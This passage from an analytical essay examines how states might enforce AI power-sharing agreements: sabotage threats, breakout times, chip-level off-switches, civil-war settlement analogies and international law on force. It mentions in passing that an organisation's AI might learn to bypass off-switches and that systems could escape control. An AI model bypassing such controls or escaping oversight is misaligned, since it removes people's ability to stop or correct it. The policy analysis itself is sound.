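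Sixteen months might be enough for some purposes. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a leader's adversaries may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes, for instance because they have caught up. A rival that is six months behind might catch up in that time if the agreement gives it the leader's technology. But if it receives only a stream of payments, it would be more dependent on the leader after sixteen months than it was at the start.

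Rivals can see the lapse coming, which gives them a reason to attack while they still can. Suppose a successful attack averts a loss of 100, and attacking brings a loss of 30 whether or not it succeeds. A rival that is certain of betrayal expects to gain 50 from attacking on the day of signing, 20 after eight months, and nothing after seventeen months. A rival that puts the chance of betrayal at one half expects to gain from attacking only in the first five months. Both are in the position of Fearon's declining state, which fights early because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if neither side has broken a rule. The agreement may therefore bring on the attack it was supposed to prevent, unless it gives the rival enough to make waiting worthwhile or keeps the threat from fading.

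### Agreeing to stay exposed

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend its whole territory against missiles, so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Hendrycks and colleagues take the treaty as a model for AI. They want formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centres, partly because even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival.

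Barnett and Scher suggest prohibiting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They would also like the great powers to start tracking all AI chips soon, before anyone can hide enough of them for a secret project. They wonder whether there is a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers", which would fix p at a high level by agreement.

The missile treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States left in June 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. The Bush administration wanted to build defences against small attacks by states such as North Korea. Russia called the decision a mistake, but there was no crisis, because Russia still had thousands of warheads and no planned American system could have stopped more than a few of them.

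An AI treaty might not end as calmly as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did after the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in 2001. That was enough notice because nobody could build a nationwide missile shield in six months. An AI leader could use the same six months to pull far ahead through an intelligence recursion. The treaty would have to require the leader to freeze its project as soon as it gave notice, and the other parties would have to be able to enforce the freeze.

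Missile defences are also easy to count, since they need large radars and launchers. A satellite could similarly spot the excavation for an underground data centre. But no inspector can confirm that a laboratory has left a software flaw unrepaired, and no sensible laboratory would leave one unrepaired while criminals were looking for it. An agreement to stay vulnerable to attack would therefore be easiest to verify for missiles and hardest for cyberattacks. Such a treaty might leave missiles as the only threat that still worked, the outcome that *Against racing to AGI* warns about.

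Barnett and Scher also consider how to lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. A threat works if rivals can detect and stop a violation within that time. States could lengthen it by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 scrapped warships. Undoing progress in AI systems would be harder. If a state already has AIs that can automate research, it may need little hardware to break out, so it might have to delete those systems and convince its rivals that it had kept no copy. Barnett and Scher expect deletion to be difficult to verify.

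Barnett and Scher see mutual sabotage as at best a stage on the way to what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Closer monitoring and longer breakout times would help both arrangements. They rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage, and low if states build an Off Switch and use it to halt development. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher openly favour a halt, but most other writers agree with them that the threats are the dangerous part.

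### Switches inside the chips

The partners could deter the host state from disconnecting a joint off-switch by requiring each chip to receive regular cryptographic authorisations to keep running. A partner could then stop a chip by withholding its next authorisation, and disconnecting the chip would also stop it, because new authorisations couldn't reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe licences of this kind as a way to disable smuggled chips, and partners in an agreement could use them on each other's chips.

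According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an emergency shutdown of this sort probably requires manufacturers to build the mechanism into the chip and protect it against tampering. Making it withstand a determined adversary may be difficult. A cruder method is to disconnect a data centre from both the grid and its backup supply, which would also stop every unrelated service in the building. Partners could confirm the disconnection by monitoring the site's power draw.

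A government would be unlikely to trust its economy to a switch that its rival had designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how two hostile blocs could share one. They describe a small processor, attached to each AI chip, that can prove how the chip has been used and restrict its future use. Each bloc would make its own version, and every device would contain both. If the two gave different outputs, the device would lock. The blocs could protect the pair by placing one bloc's tamper-proof casing inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of security from about 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent, which they do not think would make the scheme unworkable.

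Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they test one device in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That offers some protection against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, since it would need many such devices. But a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the controlled system, and inspectors would have only a one in a thousand chance of catching it.

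Chips already in use pose a more immediate problem. If the world's stock doubles every year and every new chip has a switch, half of all chips will still lack one after a year, and an eighth after three years. A leader that wanted to be able to break the agreement could reserve the old chips for its most important project. The parties would need another threat until they had retired or registered those chips, but under the earlier assumption an outside attack would have only a 10 per cent chance of success after three years.

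### Handing over control while the threat still works

The parties could also develop AI in small supervised steps, so that the leader never gains much by cheating at any one step. Baruch similarly wanted his treaty to specify its stages in advance, because each completed stage would give the parties more confidence in the next. Stages help as long as a cheater would lose the benefit of later ones. But nothing follows the final stage, so if the leader becomes invulnerable then, its partners again have no way to hold it to the agreement.

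They are in a better position if they already hold what the agreement promised them. A rival's ability to attack is like an asset that loses value every month, and the leader can persuade it not to use that ability by paying for the loss as it occurs. With the same numbers as before, the payments would look like this:

| Months after signing | Chance that an attack succeeds | Rival's gain from attacking | Total the leader has handed over |
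|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 63% | 33 | 17 |
| 8 | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 12 | 40% | 10 | 40 |
| 17 | 30% | 0 | 50 |

At every point, the transfers the rival has received make up for the declining value of its threat, so it has no reason to attack early. The leader has no reason to break the agreement either, because each transfer leaves less for it to win. After seventeen months the rival can no longer threaten anything, but it has half the prize. The leader makes more than half of the transfers in the first eight months, which is much earlier than a leader would probably choose.

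All of this assumes that the leader cannot take back what it has handed over. Money is a poor choice because, as *Demonstrating Restraint* notes, a sum that is enormous today might look trivial after AI has transformed the economy. A leader with a decisive advantage could take back a factory or an island whenever it liked. The transfers would therefore have to reduce the leader's ability to seize things, for example by placing advanced chips on the rival's territory or by giving the rival copies of the models and the knowledge to improve them. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another state's survival.

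Permanent transfers also protect against a change of government. Even if today's leaders sincerely intend to share, their successors may not, and the temptation of overwhelming power could change the minds of the people who signed. But nobody can recall the transferred models if the recipient turns out to be reckless or lets terrorists obtain them. A leading country that fears losing control of AI may consider a second superintelligence project in another country more dangerous than a broken treaty.

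### The point at which civil-war settlements fail

Governments and rebel groups that share power after a civil war face the same difficulty. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) examines 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only a fifth ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Walter argues that the parties could often agree on terms, and that they drafted at least a ceasefire in nearly all the wars with formal talks. In Walter's account, the talks failed because the terms required both sides to disarm.

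States that make peace keep their armies, so if one cheats, the other can defend itself about as well as before. But the parties to a civil war have to merge their forces, after which they can neither enforce the agreement nor survive an attack. Disarming gradually does not remove the danger, because at some point a group can no longer defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel forces in Rhodesia, said he would rather control the army and leave every seat in Parliament to his enemy Ian Smith than have a majority in Parliament while Smith had the army.

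Outside guarantors made a large difference to whether settlements succeeded. Walter counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years, and as guaranteed if another state promised to protect the parties while they carried it out.

| | Civil wars | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Formal talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Formal talks, without a guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No formal talks | 24 | 0 |

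Walter combines the last two rows and reports 2 settlements in 35 wars without a guarantee. That exaggerates the contrast, because most of those 35 wars never reached negotiations. Among wars with talks, all six with a guarantee were settled, compared with two of the eleven without one, which is still a large difference for so few cases. Some of the difference may arise because outsiders prefer to guarantee agreements that already look promising. Five years is also a short test. Sudan's 1972 settlement counts as a success, but the government abandoned it in 1983 and the war resumed.

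For a state that relies on sabotage to protect its share of AI, losing the ability to sabotage is like disarming. It may be worse, because technical progress can cause the loss at a time nobody agreed to, and the weaker side may not notice. The usual remedy is a third-party guarantor. Walter says that a guarantor needs its own interest in the agreement, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a visible willingness to use that force. No state would have enough force against a leader with a decisive strategic advantage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that specially designed chips could act as the trusted third party, because the major powers would struggle to find any institution they all trusted. Since chips cannot use force to punish a breach, they would have to make a breach impossible.

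In Walter's cases, the agreements that gave each side the most political and military power needed the weakest guarantees. Sudan's agreement had little behind it except a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie, but it contained some of the most detailed federal arrangements in the study. In the deterrence model, too, a better share makes up for a weaker threat. Some political scientists go further than Walter and argue that former enemies can build enough trust through power-sharing institutions, without depending on the goodwill of outsiders.

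Nuclear weapons may help too. If Fearon is right that AI will not disarm a nuclear power, such a state will never become as helpless as a rebel group that has given up its weapons. Its agreement with the leader would resemble a peace between states, which is easier to keep, and the agreement could survive even if the state lost its ability to sabotage AI projects. If AI does make nuclear forces useless, the civil-war record is the better guide to whether the agreement would last.

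The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, were also alike in that neither side had a disciplined army of its own that could launch a surprise attack. Armed peasants did much of the fighting in Colombia, and Yemen's royalists had to bargain with tribal leaders before each large operation. After agreeing, the politicians bought the loyalty of the generals or the tribes, which gave them fairly neutral forces without a dangerous period of disarmament.

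Multi-Sovereign MAIM would apply a similar idea to AI by leaving no state with a frontier project of its own. All research using more than a set amount of computing power would take place at the international organisation's sites, and the limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient. The organisation could use its most advanced AI only for restricted purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences. The proposal cites the European Coal and Steel Community as an example of how quickly such an organisation can be set up. France announced the plan in May 1950, and the institutions began working in the summer of 1952. But the six founders were pooling coal and steel, and none of them was giving up a chance to dominate the others.

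Under this plan, the organisation would become the leader that everyone else had to restrain. Its members would keep the right to attack its sites if someone captured the organisation, but that threat, like any other, could weaken over time, because the sites would have the best AI available to defend them. The off-switches might remain effective for longer, provided neither staff nor the AI learned to bypass them.

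## Whose share the threat protects, and whether it is lawful

A right to attack a data centre is worth little to a state without the means to do so. A guarantee based on sabotage therefore protects the few governments that have the means, and everyone else has to depend on them.

### What three kinds of state can claim

In the deterrence model, a leader that faces a chance p of sabotage expects (1 − p)V − pC from a bid for dominance. It will keep an agreement only if the agreement leaves it at least that much. The most that the threat can protect for everyone else is therefore

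V − [(1 − p)V − pC] = p(V + C)

or the whole prize, if that is smaller. With V at 100 and C at 60, as before, three kinds of state might fare like this:

| State | Chance that it can disable the project | Largest share its threat can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Superpower | 50% | 80 |
| Middle power with cyber forces | 10% | 16 |
| State with neither missiles nor cyber forces | 0% | 0 |

The percentages are invented, and the table assumes that the leader is sure the attack will come. A middle power such as Britain or Japan might not carry it out. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of averting 100 units of harm, it is not worthwhile for a middle power that would lose more than 10 units by attacking, even if that power is certain that a bid is under way. An American ally could easily lose more than that, because it relies on the United States for its defence.

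Middle powers could threaten sabotage together. If five of them each had an independent 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41 per cent, and together they could protect about 66 units, or 13 each. Their chances would probably not be independent, though. If all five relied on the same software flaw, fixing it would leave none of them able to carry out the threat.

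In an essay on how middle powers could avoid being left behind, Forethought puts more weight on what the United States needs from them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that only the Dutch firm ASML makes a type of machine critical for advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced ones. Forethought suggests that these countries trade chips for access to frontier AI, and threaten to supply China if Washington refuses. It admits that governments are not now discussing anything close to this.

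Supplying chips gives the middle powers little protection once the leader has superintelligence and no longer needs its suppliers. Forethought therefore proposes that the middle powers demand kill switches on American data centres as part of the power-sharing agreement. A switch would give Japan or the Netherlands nearly a superpower's ability to sabotage AI projects, but only if the United States agreed to install it. Forethought warns that the middle powers' leverage shrinks the longer they wait to use it.

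A state with neither chips nor cyber forces also benefits when the United States or China stops the other's bid, because it escapes domination by a single power. It has no such protection against terms the two agree between themselves. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and want to halt the development of superintelligence, shows how such a state might fare. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would settle disputes and amend the treaty. Surprise inspections would need the Council's approval by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Other members could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Every member would have the right to sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, but most would lack the means to do so.

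### A veto is not a share

Barnett and Scher observe that the threat of sabotage could stall AI progress without any international cooperation. That makes the threat a veto, but a share requires the leader to do things, such as hand over benefits, consult its partners before it acts, and listen to their answers.

Suppose a joint project would produce 100 units, and the United States and China can each stop it, leaving everyone with nothing. Their power to stop it doesn't determine how they divide the 100. If the United States can make the final offer, China is better off accepting 1 unit than refusing, and the reverse is true if China makes the final offer. A third state that cannot stop the project is worse off. If the other two had planned to give it 10 units, they could go ahead without it and split those 10. It can bargain for a share only if it contributes something to the project. If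 its machines would raise the total to 130, it can ask for up to 30.

A veto can still help a state negotiate a share, but it is a clumsy way to enforce one. Suppose a rival's attack would have a 60 per cent chance of success and would set the rival back 30 units either way. The rival will not attack over a loss of less than 50 units. A leader that withholds 10 units a year stays well below that threshold each time, yet has withheld 50 after five years. The rival might respond to the accumulated loss, but it would have to decide when to start a war, and the most recent loss would always be small.

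Good faith is even harder to enforce. The leader could make up its mind before holding the meetings the agreement requires, or hand over its models a few months late and use safety testing as an excuse. A government is unlikely to bomb a data centre over breaches like these, so milder penalties, such as withholding chips, fit them better.

The threat also does not restrain a company or political faction that uses AI to take over its own country. Such a group may need only control of existing models, not a new training run, so it might never cross a red line that foreign governments monitor. It could also keep giving the foreign partners their full share, so that they have a reason to leave it alone. If the partners did attack, they would hurt the country's citizens as well as its new rulers.

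Forethought counts this danger as a reason to keep middle powers strong. If the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, the failure would be global. Several independent centres of power would limit the damage, though they could not prevent the takeover. But an agreement between states gives each share to a government, and the threat of sabotage does not force that government to pass any of it on to its people.

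### The price of a frozen balance

Wildeford and Delaney see a frozen balance of power as a drawback for the United States, which would give up its chance to reshape the world order. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, and so gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. On this view, the balance would tip towards China rather than freeze.

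Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up America's technological lead. MAIM's proponents are less clear about what would happen to that lead. Hendrycks and Khoja describe threatened sabotage as an effort to keep "some balance of power", whereas the TIME article presented MAIM to American readers as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". Both descriptions can be true only if the United States keeps a lead too small to frighten its rivals.

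The usual answer is that a frozen balance is better than domination, which is certainly true for the state that would be dominated. Before the race is decided, whether a state should prefer a freeze depends on its chance of winning. In Forethought's example of a fixed split, where units are valued by order of magnitude, a race turns a country's 10 units into either 10,000 or 1, while a freeze leaves it with 10.

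| Chance of winning the race | What the race is worth | Freeze | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 25% | 10 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 10 | 5,000 |

Only a state with less than a 25 per cent chance of winning should prefer the freeze. At even odds, both sides would rather race than freeze, but an equal split is far better for both than either. The objection is therefore strong against a bare veto but much weaker against one that leads to a share.

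The case for a freeze is stronger if a race is dangerous. Suppose a race might end in a war or a loss of control that leaves both countries with 1 unit. If the two countries are otherwise equally likely to win, a freeze is better for both when the chance of such a disaster is above 50 per cent. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning otherwise would need to put the chance of disaster above 72 per cent to prefer a freeze. These thresholds fall if extinction counts as much worse than being left with 1 unit, as it surely should. So people who expect superintelligence to escape control mind a frozen balance much less than people who expect their own country to win.

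### Coercion or self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues as calling the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the pursuit of total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and a threat of sabotage is a proportionate response to it. They also write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

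A threat can be both coercive and defensive, so the two sides disagree more about what justifies the threat than about what it is. Self-defence justifies it if the target really is bidding for complete power. It does not justify harming a state that was running a consumer chatbot, and about seven in ten alarms in the earlier example were false. Nor does it justify using threats to extract a larger share from a leader that has made no such bid. Rivals have a better case if the leader has promised in a treaty not to make one, because they are then holding it to a limit it accepted.

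Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are analysing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, and that analysts of MAD were likewise not calling for nuclear war. But the TIME article also urges the United States to threaten retaliation, and international law restricts threats as well as attacks.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a particular use of force would be illegal, a declared readiness to use it is an illegal threat. A government may therefore break the law by announcing that it will bomb a rival's data centre, even if it never carries out the attack.

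Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors writing in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, list three exceptions to the ban: the affected state's consent, Security Council authorisation, and self-defence. The Council is unlikely to authorise an attack on an American, Chinese or Russian project, because each of those countries can veto its resolutions. A state attacking one of these projects without consent would therefore have to rely on self-defence.

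Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. On the strictest reading, it must wait until an attack has begun. Many governments accept that it may act somewhat earlier, drawing on the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

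On a broader view, a state may use its last real opportunity to stop an attack that an enemy is preparing. The American government went further in 2002 and claimed a right to act even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain. Grimal and Pollard defend pre-emptive action against grave threats that are not imminent in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), and call their position highly provocative.

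Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. They were thinking of ordinary research, and Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that an intelligence recursion is a rival's last opportunity to defend itself. That would explain the rival's urgency, but the rival would also have to show that an attack was coming, and it fears that the leader will soon be *able* to attack. The fear of a runaway AI fits Article 51 no better, since nobody would be planning an attack.

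The Security Council rejected a similar argument in 1981. Israel said it had destroyed the Osirak reactor in self-defence, and the Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. It passed no such resolution after the strikes on Iran in June 2025, but the United States could have vetoed one, so the lack of a resolution is weak evidence about the law. If norms become more tolerant of sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the law may change too, but a state that attacks before then would be relying on a right that most lawyers do not recognise.

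A state's bid for dominance, by contrast, may break no rule. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds glaring inadequacies in how international law regulates peacetime military preparations, especially those involving disruptive technologies. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. Without an agreement, the law therefore tends to protect a leading state that alarms other states and to condemn a rival that tries to stop it.

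If a rival attacks with missiles, the laws of war apply as well. According to the law website Just Security, Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain in 2026 started an international armed conflict with both countries, and the laws of war governed its attacks on data centres whether or not Iran had a right to use force there. Those laws allow attacks only on military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. A laboratory that trains a model mainly for civilian customers would be a doubtful military objective, even if its owner might later use the model to plan a war.

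### Sabotage short of force

The law is more permissive on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, a cyber operation's legality generally depends on the nature and extent of its effects. Setting a data centre on fire looks like a use of force, but quietly spoiling a training run probably does not. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

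Corn and Jensen analyse data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a rival uses to train its AI. They find no rule that bans cyber sabotage as such. The main restriction is the principle of non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters that international law leaves each state to decide for itself. Whether sabotage breaks this principle depends on the outcome the saboteur intends, so corrupting data is more likely to be unlawful if the aim is to dictate the other government's choices.

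Secret sabotage that only slows a rival down may be lawful, but the rival learns nothing from it. Adding a demand to stop a project or sign an agreement makes sabotage far more useful as a deterrent, but also brings it much closer to unlawful coercion.

When one state breaks its obligations to another, the victim may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the offender comply. Corn and Jensen think that ordinary AI research would rarely give a rival grounds for countermeasures. But if a leading state broke a power-sharing treaty, its partners could lawfully respond with some cyber operations that the rule against intervention would otherwise forbid, provided that these were proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

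They still could not respond with missiles. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), countermeasures do not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force. After a breach, the law therefore allows at most roughly the response that was least likely to deter in the model, a cyberattack with a modest chance of success. Countermeasures also favour powerful states. One member of the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the articles, warned during its debates that strong powers might abuse countermeasures against weak ones, whose own countermeasures might be "confined to diplomatic protest notes".

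### Whether the agreement itself would be valid

A leader that wanted to escape a power-sharing agreement might argue that it had never been bound. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if its conclusion was "procured" by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter (FCDO, 1980). *Consequences of the Prohibition of the Use of Force* (Bothe, 1967), written when the article was still a draft, explains that only a forbidden threat has this effect. The United States has never ratified the convention, but the International Court of Justice treats the rule as part of general international law.

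The result depends on how the rival obtained the leader's signature:

| How the rival obtained the signature | Likely result under Article 52 |
|---|---|
| It threatened to withhold chips or side with another power | Valid, because economic pressure is not force |
| It threatened to spoil training runs without physical damage | Probably valid, though the threat may be unlawful intervention |
| It threatened missile strikes unless the leader signed | Probably void |
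| It made no demand, but the leader feared an attack | Probably valid, because a link would be hard to prove |
| The leader signed freely a treaty that punishes later breaches | Valid, though a forcible punishment might be illegal |

The middle row describes the most forceful version of MAIM. The only good argument for such a treaty would be that the threat was itself lawful self-defence, which raises the dispute over Article 51 again.

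Coercion would be hard to prove in the less obvious cases. In the early 1970s, Iceland suggested to the International Court of Justice that it had made a fishing agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The court agreed that force would make a treaty void, but refused to consider a vague charge without evidence. The leading state would have better evidence of coercion if its rivals discussed their escalation ladders openly, as the proponents of MAIM want.

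If the leader did prove its case, the whole agreement would collapse, because Article 44 does not allow the parties to keep some clauses of a coerced treaty and drop others. Under Article 45, a state that knowingly goes on accepting a treaty loses the right to raise several objections, but coercion is not one of them. The leader could sign under threat, enjoy several years of peace, and object once it was strong enough to resist an attack. Under Article 65, it could even wait to object until a partner demanded its share.

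Article 69 would then let the leader demand that its partners restore, as far as possible, the position before the treaty. Acts a state performs in good faith under a void treaty normally remain lawful, but the state responsible for the coercion loses that protection. A rival that had obtained chips and model weights by threatening missile strikes could therefore have to return them, including those the leader had handed over early to make its promise believable.

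A court might never decide the matter. The convention sends disputes over Article 52 to conciliation if the parties have not settled them within a year, and China has rejected even that procedure. When the International Law Commission (1966) was drafting the rule, one member warned that treaties would become unstable if nobody impartial could determine what counted as coercion. A leader with a decisive advantage hardly needs a legal excuse, but having one might keep its allies and its own officials from objecting. The leader would not have this excuse if the treaty had been signed without a threat of force.

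Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that cites Article 51 and authorises "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, as a last resort against anyone developing superintelligence. Members agree in advance not to treat these actions as aggression if they meet the treaty's conditions. This may count as consent, but lawyers disagree about whether a state that consents to an attack years ahead is still bound if it objects when the attack comes. If the clause conflicted with a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement, Article 53 would void the whole treaty. A joint off-switch that both sides had freely agreed to install would raise far fewer of these problems.

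States outside the treaty have not consented, but the draft exposes them to the same attacks. A member that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and remains exposed afterwards. Scher and colleagues list being able to own and make AI chips without facing a "protective response" as an incentive to join. A small country with a chip industry might see this as an ultimatum, and could argue under Article 52 that it signed because of a threat of force. Such countries had reason to want that rule. In remarks reproduced by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises on international law, Sierra Leone called the rules against coerced treaties particularly important for former colonies, some of which were still bound by one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements.

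## Guarantees that do not rest on sabotage

Several analysts would rather make attacks on AI projects unattractive than threaten to carry them out. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues sorts the options by how they affect a government considering an attack. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed ("protect and preempt"), worsen the consequences for the attacker ("threaten and respond"), or make peace more appealing ("reassure and reward").

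### Protect, threaten or reassure

Protection includes shooting down missiles, hiding facilities, hardening them, and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. It requires nothing from other states, and nobody has to believe a promise, because the defences are already in place. But the defender has to spend money and accept slower AI progress in advance. It also needs separate defences against missiles, hacking and the bribery of engineers, and an attacker can exploit whichever the defender has neglected. The "preempt" part means destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, which Mueller warns could start a major war.

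Threats of retaliation cost little until someone has to carry them out. Mueller thinks they may be cheaper than protecting everything, because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. Threats work best against a large, open attack and worst against sabotage the victim cannot trace.

Reassurance is the closest of the three to power-sharing, because it gives the rival something. It could include joint projects between American and Chinese companies, more openness about American plans, or deliberately leaving American data centres exposed. Mueller cautions that reputations change slowly and that a suspicious government will always find evidence for its suspicions. He also suggests that a partnership without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies could restrain Washington. Forethought's draft treaty would only partly allow them to do so, because the United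 States could block enforcement against itself.

According to Mueller, rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A leader can use such rewards to keep a rival from attacking, because it can stop the rewards if the rival misbehaves. A power-sharing agreement also needs a benefit that the rival can withhold from the leader.

### A pledge not to attack

Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium combines all three approaches. The United States could adopt the mutual promise not to attack AI projects as official doctrine, and would avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries. Each side would watch the other's AI programme closely, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience in both the AI industry and the rest of society, including better cybersecurity and plans for running essential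 services after an attack.

Mazarr expects advanced AI to cause a series of separate emergencies, such as a system escaping control or a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, so bombing a Chinese data centre would do little to prevent them. The US and Chinese governments could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as biological terrorism.

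The promise not to attack also has a commitment problem, because a state that is falling behind gains most from breaking it when the leader is close to superintelligence. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, and relies on defences and the prospect of retaliation to make an attack futile. The promise would still help explain the defences, since a state that hardens its data centres while renouncing attacks on others looks less like it is preparing a bid for dominance.

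Resilient Equilibrium is meant to ensure that each country's AI programme survives, but it does not entitle any country to a share of another's. Each state relies on its own ability to keep up to avoid domination. An article on the American national-security website Lawfare similarly favours parity, arguing that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Cooperation could then help both superpowers reach transformative AI at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power and leave neither depending much on the other's promise. Parity between the two leaders would not give this security to a country without a frontier project.

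Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout requires less of other governments, because the United States could adopt it alone. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards, instead of launching on warning. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

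The ability to counter new weapons matters most to the side that is behind. If China could counter weapons invented by an American superintelligence, it would have less to fear from losing the race and less reason to attack. However, countering those weapons may require an AI nearly as capable, in which case the ability would protect a close follower much better than a distant one.

### What protection does to the backstop

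These plans conflict with MAIM over whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Hardening a project gives a nervous rival less reason to attack it when it is innocent, but also protects a leader that breaks its word.

The earlier model shows how much of each a state can have. As before, a successful attack spares the rival a loss of 100, but the rival loses 30 by attacking. The leader gains 100 from winning and loses an extra 60 if it is disabled. The last column assumes that the rival always detects a breach and attacks whenever attacking is worthwhile.

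| Chance that an attack succeeds | How sure the rival must be before it attacks | Least the leader must keep for the agreement to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | Nothing |
| 60% | 50% | 4 |
| 40% | 75% | 36 |
| 35% | 86% | 44 |
| 30% or less | It never attacks | 100 |

Some hardening against attack is an improvement. When attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time, a rival will strike on fairly weak evidence. At 40 per cent, it needs to be 75 per cent sure before it strikes, which rules out acting on a single alarm. The leader will still keep an agreement that leaves it with half.

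The arrangement fails if the projects are hardened a little more. Once the chance of success falls to 30 per cent, an attack is not worthwhile even for a rival that is certain of betrayal, and a leader that knows this can break the agreement without fearing an attack. The governments would therefore have to keep their projects within a fairly narrow range of vulnerability, which neither can measure. A laboratory might leave that range unintentionally by improving its security to keep out criminals.

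The range is narrower still if the rival can miss a breach. A rival that waited for a second source, as in the earlier example, would be sure enough to attack but would detect only 64 per cent of bids. If attacks succeed 40 per cent of the time, the leader then has about a 26 per cent chance of losing its project, and will break any agreement that leaves it with less than 59, including an equal split.

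Some kinds of protection don't weaken the threat of sabotage. A state can protect its missiles, command networks and cyber units while leaving its data centres exposed. It then has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and its rivals can still disable its AI project. Protecting hospitals and water supplies from cyberattack doesn't weaken the threat either.

Mueller considers the ability to trace covert attacks clearly desirable, but its effect on a backstop that relies on sabotage is mixed. A victim is less likely to retaliate against the wrong country, but a rival that can no longer hide its role may hesitate to use mild sabotage.

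Deliberate exposure would also be hard to maintain. Mueller attributes mutual vulnerability in the nuclear age mainly to the physics of missile defence, and much less to any American desire to remain vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty therefore required the superpowers to give up a defence that neither could build well. Once a state learned to protect its AI projects, only its own restraint would keep them exposed. The American government would also have to impose that restraint on several private companies whose sites partly duplicate one another. Those companies might also resist paying for protection, so the United States could end up with an industry that is neither well defended nor reliably vulnerable.

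### How fast AI has to advance

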